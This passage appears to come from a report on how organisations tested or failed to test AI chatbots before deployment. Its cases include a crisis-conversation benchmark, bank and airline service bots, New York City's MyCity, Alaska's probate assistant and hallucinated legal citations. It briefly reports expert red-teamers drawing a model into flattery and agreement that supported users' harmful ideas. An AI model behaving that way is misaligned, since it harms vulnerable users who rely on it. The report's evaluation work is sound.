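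### How chatbots perform on simulated crises

None of these services had a generative model do the counselling. A crisis line considering that step can consult *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the AI company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of its 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Of these, 299 were single exchanges, and nearly all the others had three user messages. Each conversation came with its own list of things a good reply should do, about ten on average. An AI drafted the lists, and clinicians revised them and weighted the items by importance.

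The researchers ran 25 models from ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, three times on every conversation. Three AI judges marked the final reply, and the majority decided whether it met each listed point. On a sample of 75 conversations, the panel agreed with individual clinicians slightly more often than the clinicians agreed with one another. A model's score is the weighted share of points that its replies met.

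| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |
| All points together | 71.4% | 88.4% |

The models were good at avoiding harm and much worse at taking the steps that clinicians wanted. In 35.3% of conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one required action on resources, such as naming a particular crisis service. The researchers examined 200 of those incomplete replies and found that 94.5% of the conversations still offered some route to human help. The other 5.5% offered none, which suggests that about 2% of all conversations with a recognised crisis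 contained no referral. A further 4% or so mentioned help earlier but left it out of the final reply.

A chatbot's referral also depends on a service that can respond. Casey (2026), in *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*, reported that young people whom chatbots had sent to the Irish service arrived in greater distress and took longer to calm. Better referrals by general-purpose chatbots could mean more work for human counsellors.

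### What a crisis line can learn from the scores

DistressBench is most useful for ruling models out. Llama 4 Maverick, the lowest scorer, met only 20.2% of the points on recognising a crisis, so a crisis line could reject it without further testing. A high score is weaker evidence that a model is ready. The top scorer, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met every point in only 40.4% of conversations. Its typical reply was 747 words, more than twice the median for all the models and longer than most people in crisis would want to read in a text message. Adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh.

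A crisis line would also need to change the measure of referrals before using it. An ordinary chatbot succeeds by sending the user to a crisis line, but here the user has already reached one. The line would need to test whether the model alerts one of the line's counsellors, how soon, and with what information. It would also need its own human baseline. The clinicians' example answers scored 98.7%, but they wrote them with the marking list in front of them, so the figure doesn't show how well a volunteer would do on a busy night. The line could have its volunteers answer the same conversations without the list.

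Rein and colleagues gave every model a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. A crisis line would write its own instruction and could spell out the steps that models tend to omit, but this may only partly work. When the researchers gave each model its own explanation of what a reply had lacked, the new reply supplied the missing point 53.2% of the time.

Short, scripted conversations cannot show how a model responds to someone who becomes more distressed over an hour. In a separate set of 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, expert testers tried to draw one Google model into bad behaviour. They recorded at least one violation in 18 of the conversations, most often flattery or agreement that supported the user's harmful ideas. Because the testers were trying to provoke failures in a single model, the result does not give a failure rate for ordinary callers, but it is a reason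 to test long conversations before using a model for them.

A crisis line should also test the complete service it would buy, including the vendor's safety filters. One model gave no reply in 7.5% of conversations, including 34.2% of those in which the user was becoming more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The line should repeat the tests before accepting an upgrade, because a newer version can score lower. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 84.9%, 3.5 percentage points below the previous version.

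## Customer service at a bank, a payments company, an airline and a city

Crisis lines have mostly kept people in charge of counselling, but many customer service departments now let AI handle whole conversations. Most of these conversations matter less than a call to a crisis line, though some are about a debt the customer can't pay, a flight to a funeral or a law that a business has to obey. Companies usually judge the results by how many contacts the system handled, how quickly it handled them and how customers rated it. These figures are easy to collect because they come largely from the system's own logs. Commonwealth Bank, Klarna and New York City all used such figures to defend their systems.

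### The voice bot at Commonwealth Bank

By July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, was using an AI voice bot to triage incoming calls. At the end of that month, the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles, half of the 90 job cuts described in Broker Daily's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025). According to Lee's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, the bank's evidence was that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

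Staff disputed this. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, a notice to members, calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to keep up. The union said the bank repeatedly refused to be open about its call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal.

The bank reversed its decision on 21 August, after about three weeks. It said its original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The bank apologised, promised to review its internal processes, and let the 45 staff choose between keeping their jobs, moving within the bank and leaving.

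The bank did not say which considerations it had missed. The union said management had admitted it didn't properly consider that the rise in calls would last for months. The union was a party to the dispute, but Lee, citing the Australian Financial Review, also reported that the bank had to concede that calls had risen.

The dispute was about workload, so it is not evidence that the bot gave callers wrong answers. The bank's mistake was in estimating how many jobs the calls accounted for. Divided among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about 44 each. If a full-time employee spends 30 hours a week on the phone, each call would have had to last about 40 minutes to fill that time. The bank may have counted other savings too, but the call figure alone could hardly justify the cut.

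The margin for error was also small. The bank had about 2,400 contact centre staff, according to Information Age, so the 45 roles were less than 2% of the total. If calls had risen by roughly 2%, the bank would have needed all 45 roles again.

### Why deflected calls are a poor measure of work removed

A deflected call is one that a bot ends without passing the caller to a person. In an invented example, a bank receives 20,000 calls a week, and a new bot deflects 2,000 of them.

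| | Calls reaching staff | Minutes per call | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bot | 20,000 | 6 | 2,000 |
| Simple calls that the bot deflects | −2,000 | 2 | −67 |
| Deflected callers who ring back | +500 | 8 | +67 |
| Growth in demand | +2,000 | 6 | +200 |
| After the bot | 20,500 | 6.4 | 2,200 |

The bot has taken over a tenth of the original calls from staff, but these were quick questions that had taken up only 3% of staff time. A quarter of those callers then ring back because the bot didn't solve their problem. These repeat calls take longer because the caller has to explain what went wrong, and they use up all the time the bot saved. Demand has also grown, so the bank needs about seven more people.

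The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. A deflection figure is the difference between the number of calls staff received and an estimate of how many they would have received without the bot. Calls can be 2,000 below that estimate and still be higher than the month before. Triage complicates the count further, because staff still have to answer the calls the bot sends to the right department.

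Staff hours are a better measure, if the bank tracks them for long enough to include its busy months and counts callers who ring back. Commonwealth Bank must have had some of this information, since it was paying for the overtime. It could also ask its experienced staff. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reported that Kathryn Sullivan, a 25-year employee, helped test a chatbot's responses before she lost her job in the cuts, and that she decided not to return.

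The bank could have avoided much of the risk by leaving posts empty as people resigned and filling them again if overtime rose. This simple form of staged handover would have saved money more slowly, but it would have spared the bank a public reversal.

### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay later, published much more about its AI than Commonwealth Bank did. In February 2024 it announced the first month's results from a customer service assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology. The figures below come from that announcement as it appears in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*.

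| Klarna's figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of all customer service chats | How difficult those chats were |
| The work of 700 full-time agents | How Klarna converted chats into jobs |
| Less than 2 minutes to resolve a problem, down from 11 | Whether the 11 minutes included harder problems |
| 25% fewer repeat inquiries | Whether some customers gave up instead of asking again |
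| Satisfaction on a par with human agents | What customers who gave no rating thought |

The fall in repeat inquiries is the most informative of these, because customers whose problems are solved have less reason to come back. But one month is a short test, and Klarna was describing its own product.

The share of chats also overstates how much of the work the assistant did. In a filing for its planned stock market listing, Klarna said the assistant did the work of more than 800 full-time staff, The Information reported. Yet in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company still outsourced work to "a few thousand" human agents. If that meant 2,000 full-time people, the assistant was doing less than 30% of the work while handling about two-thirds of the chats. The comparison is rough, because human agents also answer phones and some may work part-time, but it suggests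 that people were still doing most of the work.

Klarna had estimated that the assistant would improve its profit by $40 million, according to Fortune (2024), and the filing reported savings of $39 million for 2024. But in the May 2025 interview, published in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), Siemiatkowski said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising the work, and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

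At the time of the interview, Klarna was trying out a scheme in which people such as students could log in and work remotely, and two agents had started. Siemiatkowski hoped the scheme would eventually replace the outsourced agents. He did not say that people would take over any of the assistant's work. His remark about quality may have been partly about outsourced human support, since he went on to say that Klarna would invest in "the quality of the human support". Information Age later described Klarna as having rehired customer service staff after replacing them with AI, which is a stronger claim than the interview supports.

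His complaint is hard to reconcile with Klarna's statistics. At the time, the company was still reporting 82% faster responses and 25% fewer repeat issues, according to the trade publication CX Dive. Both figures match the first month's results (a drop from 11 minutes to 2 is 82%). If quality had fallen since then, it was not visible in those figures. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that one outside engineer who tried the assistant found that it recited Klarna's documents and acted as a filter before human support. This is one person's experience, but such a filter could produce excellent speed figures.

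Klarna has since expanded its use of AI. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, CX Dive (2025) reported. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which the board signed in February 2026, describes an assistant that handles support and takes complaints in more than 25 markets. Customers can ask for a human agent or a callback if the assistant can't resolve their problem. Klarna surveys customers after phone and chat contacts, asking separately whether their problem was resolved and how satisfied they were. But it has not set any targets with deadlines for its effects on customers.

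In November 2026 Klarna opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that can buy products and handle returns and restaurant bookings (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). Good results in answering questions would be weak evidence that this assistant is ready, because a mistaken purchase immediately costs the customer money.

### Air Canada's answer about bereavement fares

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a refund on 17 November, which Air Canada refused.

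The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a page or in a chat, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

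Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot's answer was probably written in advance, not hallucinated. If so, one employee could have found the mistake by comparing each scripted reply with the page it linked to.

Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the chat to ask how large the discount would be, but the call did not reveal the error either. A representative estimated the fare at about C$380 each way, and there was no evidence that the two discussed whether Moffatt could claim the discount afterwards. No Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" until February 2023.

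### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a generative chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in early 2024 and got advice that would have led businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses* (2026), the chatbot's answers indicated that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, landlords could discriminate against tenants with government housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash.

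Officials knew about the risk. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reported that Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had raised the Air Canada case during a panel discussion and said, "That can't happen to government." After the tests, the city corrected some answers, appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take, and warned users not to treat its replies as legal or professional advice. That warning undercut the chatbot's purpose, since business owners were using it to find out what the rules were.

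In March 2025 the city nevertheless widened the chatbot's scope to general government services. City auditors then examined it as part of a larger review, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s* (2025). When they asked how a business should dispose of its rubbish, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, but gave a detailed answer the second time. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the reply. When the auditors recommended structured testing, the technology office said it already did this, but the evidence it supplied was a one-page summary of a 2023 test.

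The office and the auditors also disagreed about how users felt. In July and August 2025, people asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of the feedback was negative, while the office said negative feedback was around 2.25% of all responses. Both percentages are consistent with the same 50 negative ratings, because 50 is 71% of 70 and about 2.3% of 2,200. Neither measures how many answers were wrong. The office's percentage counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors' percentage may overstate dissatisfaction, since annoyed people are probably more likely to leave a rating.

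The office's claim of more than 95% accuracy had a similar problem. The office divided by the prompts in one recorded category instead of all the questions people asked. When the auditors divided by all the questions, they got weekly rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The office had also left out answers that its own reviewers had marked as having "room for improvement".

The chatbot stayed online for nearly two years after the reporters' tests. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for budget savings when he announced its removal in January 2026. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the reporters' work. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and was directing visitors to its main website.

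The city still uses AI elsewhere. Its 311 app, for example, can match a resident's photo to the right type of service request, a much narrower task than explaining the law. In 2025 the city council passed a law creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate the risks of agencies' tools and handle public complaints. The city was supposed to set up the office by June 2026 and had budgeted $1.4 million for six employees. In July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign that the office existed.

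### What volume, speed and satisfaction figures leave out

Lunar, an online bank, reports that 80% of its customer sessions end without a person having to step in. *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026) quotes Lunar's technology chief as saying that 70% of these sessions get the top satisfaction rating, a higher share than when people answered everything. The system may well be good, but the 80% could include customers who gave up in frustration, since they can look the same in the logs as customers whose problems were solved.

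Lunar's comparison of ratings is also uneven because the AI's score covers only the sessions it finished, while the earlier score covered every problem that customers brought. Suppose that human staff used to get top ratings on 75% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones, and that 80% of questions were easy. Their overall score would have been 67%. An AI system that handled only the easy questions and scored 70% would appear to beat the staff, even though they scored 75% on those questions. Lunar could make a fairer comparison by sending a random sample of easy questions to its staff.

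Satisfaction surveys are even less useful for finding wrong answers, because customers usually rate a conversation before they know whether the answer was right. Moffatt might have given Air Canada a positive rating straight after the chat, because the reply was quick, clear and welcome. Counting repeat contacts would have caught this case, because Moffatt kept emailing the airline, but it would miss a shop owner who followed MyCity's advice and never learned that it was unlawful.

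To find those errors, someone who knows the rules has to read the answers. MyCity's chatbot received about 250 questions a week in the summer of 2025, so at three minutes each, one person could have checked every answer in about 12 hours a week. Klarna's assistant had 2.3 million conversations in a month, so Klarna would have to check a sample and include extra conversations on subjects where a mistake is expensive.

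Averages also hide the customers with the most at stake because there are few of them, as with callers in danger on a helpline. Klarna recognises in its policy that some customers need more care, including people who are bereaved, ill or short of money. It can offer them payment holidays, repayment plans or a reduced balance. But in the process described in the annual report, trained employees notice signs of vulnerability during a conversation, which they can't do in a chat that only the assistant handles.

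Offering a human agent on request helps customers who know they need one. Someone who asks about a late fee and mentions in passing that their husband has died may not think to request an agent. Klarna could test how its assistant handles such customers by having people pose as them and counting how many it transfers to an employee.

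## The Alaska courts' probate chatbot

The Alaska Court System spent more than a year testing a generative chatbot before letting the public use it, whereas New York City put its MyCity chatbot online and left reporters and auditors to find the mistakes. The test results led the Alaska court to give its chatbot a smaller role than it had planned. The Alaska Virtual Assistant, or AVA, answers questions about probate, the process in which a court authorises someone to distribute a dead person's property.

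### What the court wanted

Alaska's courts have a self-help centre where trained employees, called facilitators, explain procedures and forms to people without lawyers. In her *State of the Judiciary Address*, Chief Justice Carney (2025) told legislators that people could phone the facilitators about family law and guardianship, but she mentioned only online resources for probate.

Stacey Marz, the courts' administrative director, wanted AVA to be a low-cost version of the family law helpline. She said in NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) that the goal was to "replicate the services" of a human facilitator. Users would describe their situation and get help, as they would on the phone.

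AVA was therefore meant to imitate human facilitators, but apparently not to replace them. This made it easier to delay the launch, because people with probate questions still had the court's web pages, whereas NEDA's users lost their helpline. But if facilitators weren't taking probate calls, the court had no ready set of human answers to compare with AVA's.

### How AVA finds its answers

The National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that helps American courts improve their work, gave the project its first grant and advised on it. Tom Martin, a lawyer who founded the legal AI company LawDroid, built the chatbot.

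AVA uses retrieval-augmented generation. When someone asks a question, the software finds the closest passages in a collection of approved text and sends them to a generative model, which writes a reply based on them. Alaska's legal team prepared the collection by turning the court's material into pairs of questions and answers, according to *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, the Cyberjustice Laboratory's summary of a webinar with the developers. AVA can also ask for details, such as the type of probate and the value of the estate when a user wants to know whether they need to go to court.

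According to *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025), the court compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic for accuracy and tone. The team also had the chatbot, AVA, cite its sources, which made its answers easier to check.

Retrieval makes hallucination less likely but doesn't prevent it. The model can still use what it learned in training, and the only safeguard is an instruction not to. If the approved text doesn't answer the question, the model may supply its own answer.

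### What the tests found

The team wrote 91 questions that people might ask about probate. Staff asked AVA each one, recorded the reply, and judged its accuracy and clarity, according to *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (Court Leader's Advantage, 2026), a web page for court managers. LawDroid then adjusted AVA to keep its answers closer to the approved content, and the team tested it again.

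Some of AVA's early answers contained incorrect legal conclusions or invented facts. When testers asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, told NBC News that the team had trouble with hallucinations whichever model it used.

Testers also objected to AVA's repeated condolences, saying they were tired of hearing them from everyone in their lives. The team removed most of them. A lawyer checking only whether the answers were legally correct might have missed this problem.

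People had to read and judge every answer in each round of testing. Jeannie Sato, the court's director of access to justice services, said the full set of questions took too long, so the team cut it to 16. She said these included questions that AVA had got wrong, complicated questions, and basic ones that users would probably ask often.

### What the short list left out

The long version of Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) is described as having 91 questions, but it has 89 numbered questions, two of which are exact repeats. Court Leader's Advantage says the short list has 15 questions, but the published list has 16, the number NBC News reported.

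| Subject | Long list | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| First steps | What to do after a death, which case to open | Much the same |
| Doubts about a will | Pressure on the person who made it, suspected forgery | Pressure only |
| Property common in Alaska | Shares in Alaska Native corporations, fishing permits | Shares only |
| Difficult relatives | A homeless heir nobody can find, an uncle who won't leave the house | Neither |
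| AVA's own limits | "Can you represent me?" | Nothing |
| Danger at home | "My husband hits me." | Nothing |

The short list covers ordinary probate well and adds a few questions, including how to close a case. But it drops the questions that tested whether AVA recognised something outside probate. A facilitator on the family law helpline would know what to do if a caller said "My husband hits me", because the helpline gives guidance on protective orders. The court first wanted AVA to reproduce the facilitator's role, which includes noticing such remarks.

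The chatbot named a law school that does not exist when asked where to get legal help, and neither list includes that question. The closest one, "Should I get a lawyer?", is only on the long list. If a new model made the same mistake, the short test could easily miss it.

Cutting the list was still a reasonable way to make frequent retesting practical, though a perfect score on 16 questions is weak evidence that errors are rare. The court could use the short list after small changes and the long one before a launch or a change of model. Martin expects to keep checking AVA as AI companies release new models and retire old ones.

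### From three months to more than fifteen

Souza said AVA "was supposed to be a three-month project", but by January 2026 it had taken well over a year and three months. Carney had told legislators on 12 February 2025 that the court would launch the chatbot "soon". Runyon wrote the same day that AVA was in its final testing phase, which lasted another 11 months.

Most of the cost was probably staff time. The team started with the court's administrator, its chief technology officer, a webmaster, and two or three staff lawyers. Runyon reported that a project like this often takes about 30% of each member's time at first. If Alaska's team had kept that up for 15 months, the total would have been about two years of full-time work for one person. By comparison, the model cost about 11 cents for 20 questions in one setup, so 100,000 questions would cost about $550.

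Marz usually prefers to release a basic version of a new system and improve it later. She made an exception for AVA because people would act on its answers, and a wrong or incomplete answer could harm them, their family or the estate. "We need to be 100% accurate," she told NBC News, and said this was very difficult with generative AI.

The court did not reach that standard. Shortly before the launch, Marz said she was not confident that chatbots could do what facilitators do, because some of their answers were inaccurate or incomplete. She thought better models might change that. In the meantime, the court lowered its goal and launched the chatbot.

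### The job AVA has now

AVA opened to the public in January 2026, according to Court Leader's Advantage. The Alaska Court System's FAQ, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, describes it as a way to learn about probate, identify useful forms and find the right self-help pages. AVA covers only probate cases under Alaska law. It cannot tell users what to do in their case, predict the outcome, review their documents or file anything.

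Some of these limits would apply to a facilitator too, since facilitators give procedural information and don't represent anyone. The bigger change is that the court warns users that AVA may make mistakes and tells them to check each reply against the web pages linked beneath it. Helpline callers don't normally have to check what a facilitator tells them.

The links make this warning more useful than the one New York City added to MyCity, because they show the user where to look. But Air Canada's chatbot also linked to a page with the correct rule, and Jake Moffatt still relied on the chatbot's answer. Links also help less when an answer is incomplete. If someone needs two forms and AVA mentions only one, the user may see that form confirmed on the linked page and stop reading.

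The court tells users that AVA provides information only from the court's own web pages. The team designed it to follow that rule, but earlier versions broke it in testing. "AVA should use only our pages" would be safer wording.

The court asks users not to enter names, addresses or financial details. It keeps transcripts of conversations so staff can improve AVA, and says it may invite outside organizations to audit the answers and publish a report.

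Techdatorom's *Alaska court AI chatbot paused after accuracy and privacy issues* (2026) claims that the court launched the chatbot, AVA, in November 2025 and had suspended it by 3 January 2026. This is almost certainly wrong, because NBC News reported on 3 January that AVA had not launched yet. Techdatorom also claims that the court didn't store conversations, which contradicts the court's description. On 21 May 2026 the Alaska Court System still offered AVA on its self-help site, with no notice of a suspension, though that doesn't establish whether it was still running at the end of the year.

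### British Columbia's Beagle+

People's Law School, a non-profit in British Columbia that teaches the public about the law, launched a similar chatbot called Beagle+ in February 2024. It covers everyday legal problems, a much wider subject than probate. Like Alaska's chatbot, it searches approved text before answering, but its software updates that text automatically from the organization's websites.

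People's Law School's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice* (2025) reports that Beagle+'s accuracy rose from 70% in April 2023 to 80% in October and 90% in December, and that the organization launched it only after accuracy reached 99%. During development, the organization used 42 test questions, most of them difficult and all from real people. Three lawyers judged how valuable each answer was and whether it was safe, meaning accurate on anything that affected the user's rights or next steps. People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) gives results for seven versions, including the four with accuracy figures above.

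| Version | Safe | Unsafe or very unsafe | Very valuable | Not valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, first instructions | 35 | 7 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-4, second instructions | 41 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| The same, with less random wording | 39 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-4-turbo, third instructions | 41 | 1 | 25 | 3 |

The second and fourth versions were equally safe, but the fourth was far more useful. Each gave one answer that the lawyers rated very unsafe, the worst category, which a safety score of 98% would not show. The third version differed from the second in only one setting and gave two more unsafe answers. With only 42 questions, the difference could be chance, but it is a good reason to retest after even a small change.

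The 99% at launch cannot be the score from one run of these questions, because one wrong answer in 42 would already lower the score to 97.6%. The 90% for December is lower than the safety scores from early November, so "accuracy" may have been a stricter measure than "safe". People's Law School doesn't explain how it calculated either percentage.

A separate 99% figure comes from live use and is better evidence. After the launch, the organization's lawyers reviewed every conversation and judged 99% of them legally accurate, though they were judging their own organization's product. More than 6,000 people used Beagle+ in 2024, so if each had one conversation, about 60 conversations needed correction. The lawyers fixed the cause each time by editing the website or changing the chatbot's instructions, but only after the user had seen the answer.

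The public evidence for Beagle+ is stronger than the evidence for AVA. People's Law School published its test questions with the chatbot's answers and the lawyers' ratings, so outsiders can check them. The school's websites had no answer to 17 of the 42 questions, so the set was a good test of whether the chatbot would say it didn't know. Alaska dropped much of that kind of testing when it shortened its list of questions.

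Both 99% figures are out of date because the chatbot has changed models. People's Law School says in *Beagle+* that the chatbot runs on ChatGPT-5.4 and warns that it "isn't perfect".

### A failed project or a careful decision

Futurism's *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed* was the harshest account, calling AVA a "hallucinating disaster" that annoyed most users. But the mistakes it described came from testing, and the annoyance NBC News reported was about condolences the team had since removed. Court Leader's Advantage called Alaska a "brave path-finder". Its podcast guests were Sato, Martin and Souza, who had all worked on AVA.

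AVA fell short of Marz's original plan. It took at least five times as long as expected, used a lot of staff time, and didn't become a substitute for a facilitator. There is also no evidence yet that people with AVA handle probate better than people with only the web pages.

Still, the court made a much better readiness decision than NEDA or New York City did. It looked for mistakes before they could harm the public, and it kept AVA offline for almost a year after the chief justice announced that the chatbot was coming soon. When tests showed that AVA couldn't do a facilitator's job, the court narrowed its role.

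The evidence that AVA was ready for that smaller job is weak. Court Leader published the test questions without AVA's answers or marks, so outsiders can't tell how many it was still getting wrong at launch. The court also can't make users treat AVA as a guide to its website. Someone who gets a clear answer may act on it without opening the links, which is the harm Marz was worried about.

The outside audit the court has suggested could measure this risk. Auditors could have probate lawyers mark errors and omissions in a random sample of real conversations. They could then ask the current version the dropped questions, starting with "My husband hits me."

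## Legal documents filed without a test of the tool

The Alaska courts tested AVA before launching it. DoNotPay, an American subscription website, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but, according to US regulators, never tested whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. Lawyers have since filed AI-written text in court without checking it, including lawyers at some of the country's largest firms.

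### DoNotPay's untested claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed at the level of a human lawyer when generating documents and giving advice. It also alleged that the company had not hired or retained any attorneys to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features. In letters to people who had commented on the case, the FTC set out two further allegations about specific advertising claims, including the claim that the service could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the customer's email address.

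DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The commissioners approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may no longer advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. According to the FTC's case summary, the same restriction applies to claims that it can substitute for any other professional service.

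The FTC mainly complained that DoNotPay lacked evidence, which doesn't prove that its documents were bad. But a test would have been affordable, since People's Law School needed only three lawyers and 42 questions to find out how often Beagle+ was unsafe. DoNotPay's customers could not easily run such a test themselves, because many people use a service like this when they don't have a lawyer. The order mainly restricts advertising, so a company that stopped comparing its product to a lawyer could probably keep selling it untested.

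### From Mata v. Avianca to more than 2,000 cases

Lawyers should be better than DoNotPay's customers at spotting bad legal work, but some have also missed it. The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and kept defending the citations after their opponents said the cases didn't exist. In June 2023 a federal judge found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them $5,000.

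Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material hallucinated by AI. It had 1,352 cases in April 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that analysed it. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Another 885 American entries involved people representing themselves.

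These counts can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many errors went unnoticed. Some of the growth may come from judges looking harder for false citations. A law firm also can't use the database to choose a safer tool, because the tool is unknown in about four-fifths of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. ChatGPT is named most often, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold specifically to lawyers.

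### How false citations reached a judge in Lacey v. State Farm

*Lacey v. State Farm* is an insurance lawsuit in California. The order and sworn statements filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) show in unusual detail how the errors got through. Two law firms, Ellis George and the much larger K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff, Jacquelyn Lacey. In April 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing a dispute about which documents State Farm could keep confidential, asked for a short brief.

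Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial due to start on 14 April, the day the brief was filed. He gathered notes for the brief with Google's Gemini and two tools made for lawyers, CoCounsel and the AI features of Westlaw Precision. On 9 April he emailed K&L Gates an outline that included case citations, without mentioning AI.

K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using CoCounsel and similar tools unless they had completed the firm's training. Neither of the K&L Gates lawyers who later gave sworn statements had access, but they received the AI's output through a colleague they trusted. One of them, a partner, read the draft for its argument and didn't check the citations. When Copeland said that Ellis George would finalise and file the brief, the partner presumed that a citation check would follow. Copeland wrongly assumed that someone had already done one.

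Wilner tried to look up the cases and couldn't verify two of them. He emailed the lawyers, who thanked him for catching the two errors and sent a revised brief the same day. It still contained about half a dozen other errors. The lawyers did not disclose that they had used AI until he ordered them to explain themselves. In all, about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

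Wilner found the two firms' conduct "tantamount to bad faith" and suggested that the worst part was resubmitting a defective brief without mentioning AI. He threw out the briefs, and Lacey lost her requests about the documents because of her lawyers' mistake. He ordered the firms to pay $31,100, made up of $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal costs. He did not punish any lawyer individually, and Lacey owed none of the money.

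Even in this well-documented case, it's unclear which product failed. Copeland said he didn't know whether a research tool had produced the errors or he had made them when copying out his notes.

### Firms that had policies

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, had rules that should have prevented the AI-generated errors. The firm requires its lawyers to complete training before using AI tools, and in that training it instructs them to "trust nothing and verify everything". *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the firm's manual also requires them to check every AI-generated citation independently before submitting anything to a court.

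On 9 April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion containing invented and misquoted authorities, which opposing lawyers noticed. In a letter to the judge, the firm admitted that its staff had not followed the AI policy and that its ordinary citation review had missed the errors. The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) put the total at about three dozen errors, including some ordinary human mistakes, and reported that it was unclear which tool the firm had used.

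In Delaware, the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger used generative AI for a seemingly smaller task, revising the text of a brief. Opposing lawyers found fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. The firm's lawyer said he had relied on a paralegal's review, and he filed a corrected version the next day. But that version kept some of the false statements and just removed the quotation marks around them.

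In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), the judge, Lori Will, held that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check. On 1 July she ordered the lawyer and the firm to explain why she should not sanction them. They had to describe how they used the tool, how they checked the citations, and what policies and training the firm had. She did not ask whether anyone had tested the tool before the firm's lawyers began using it.

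### The Stanford test of legal research products

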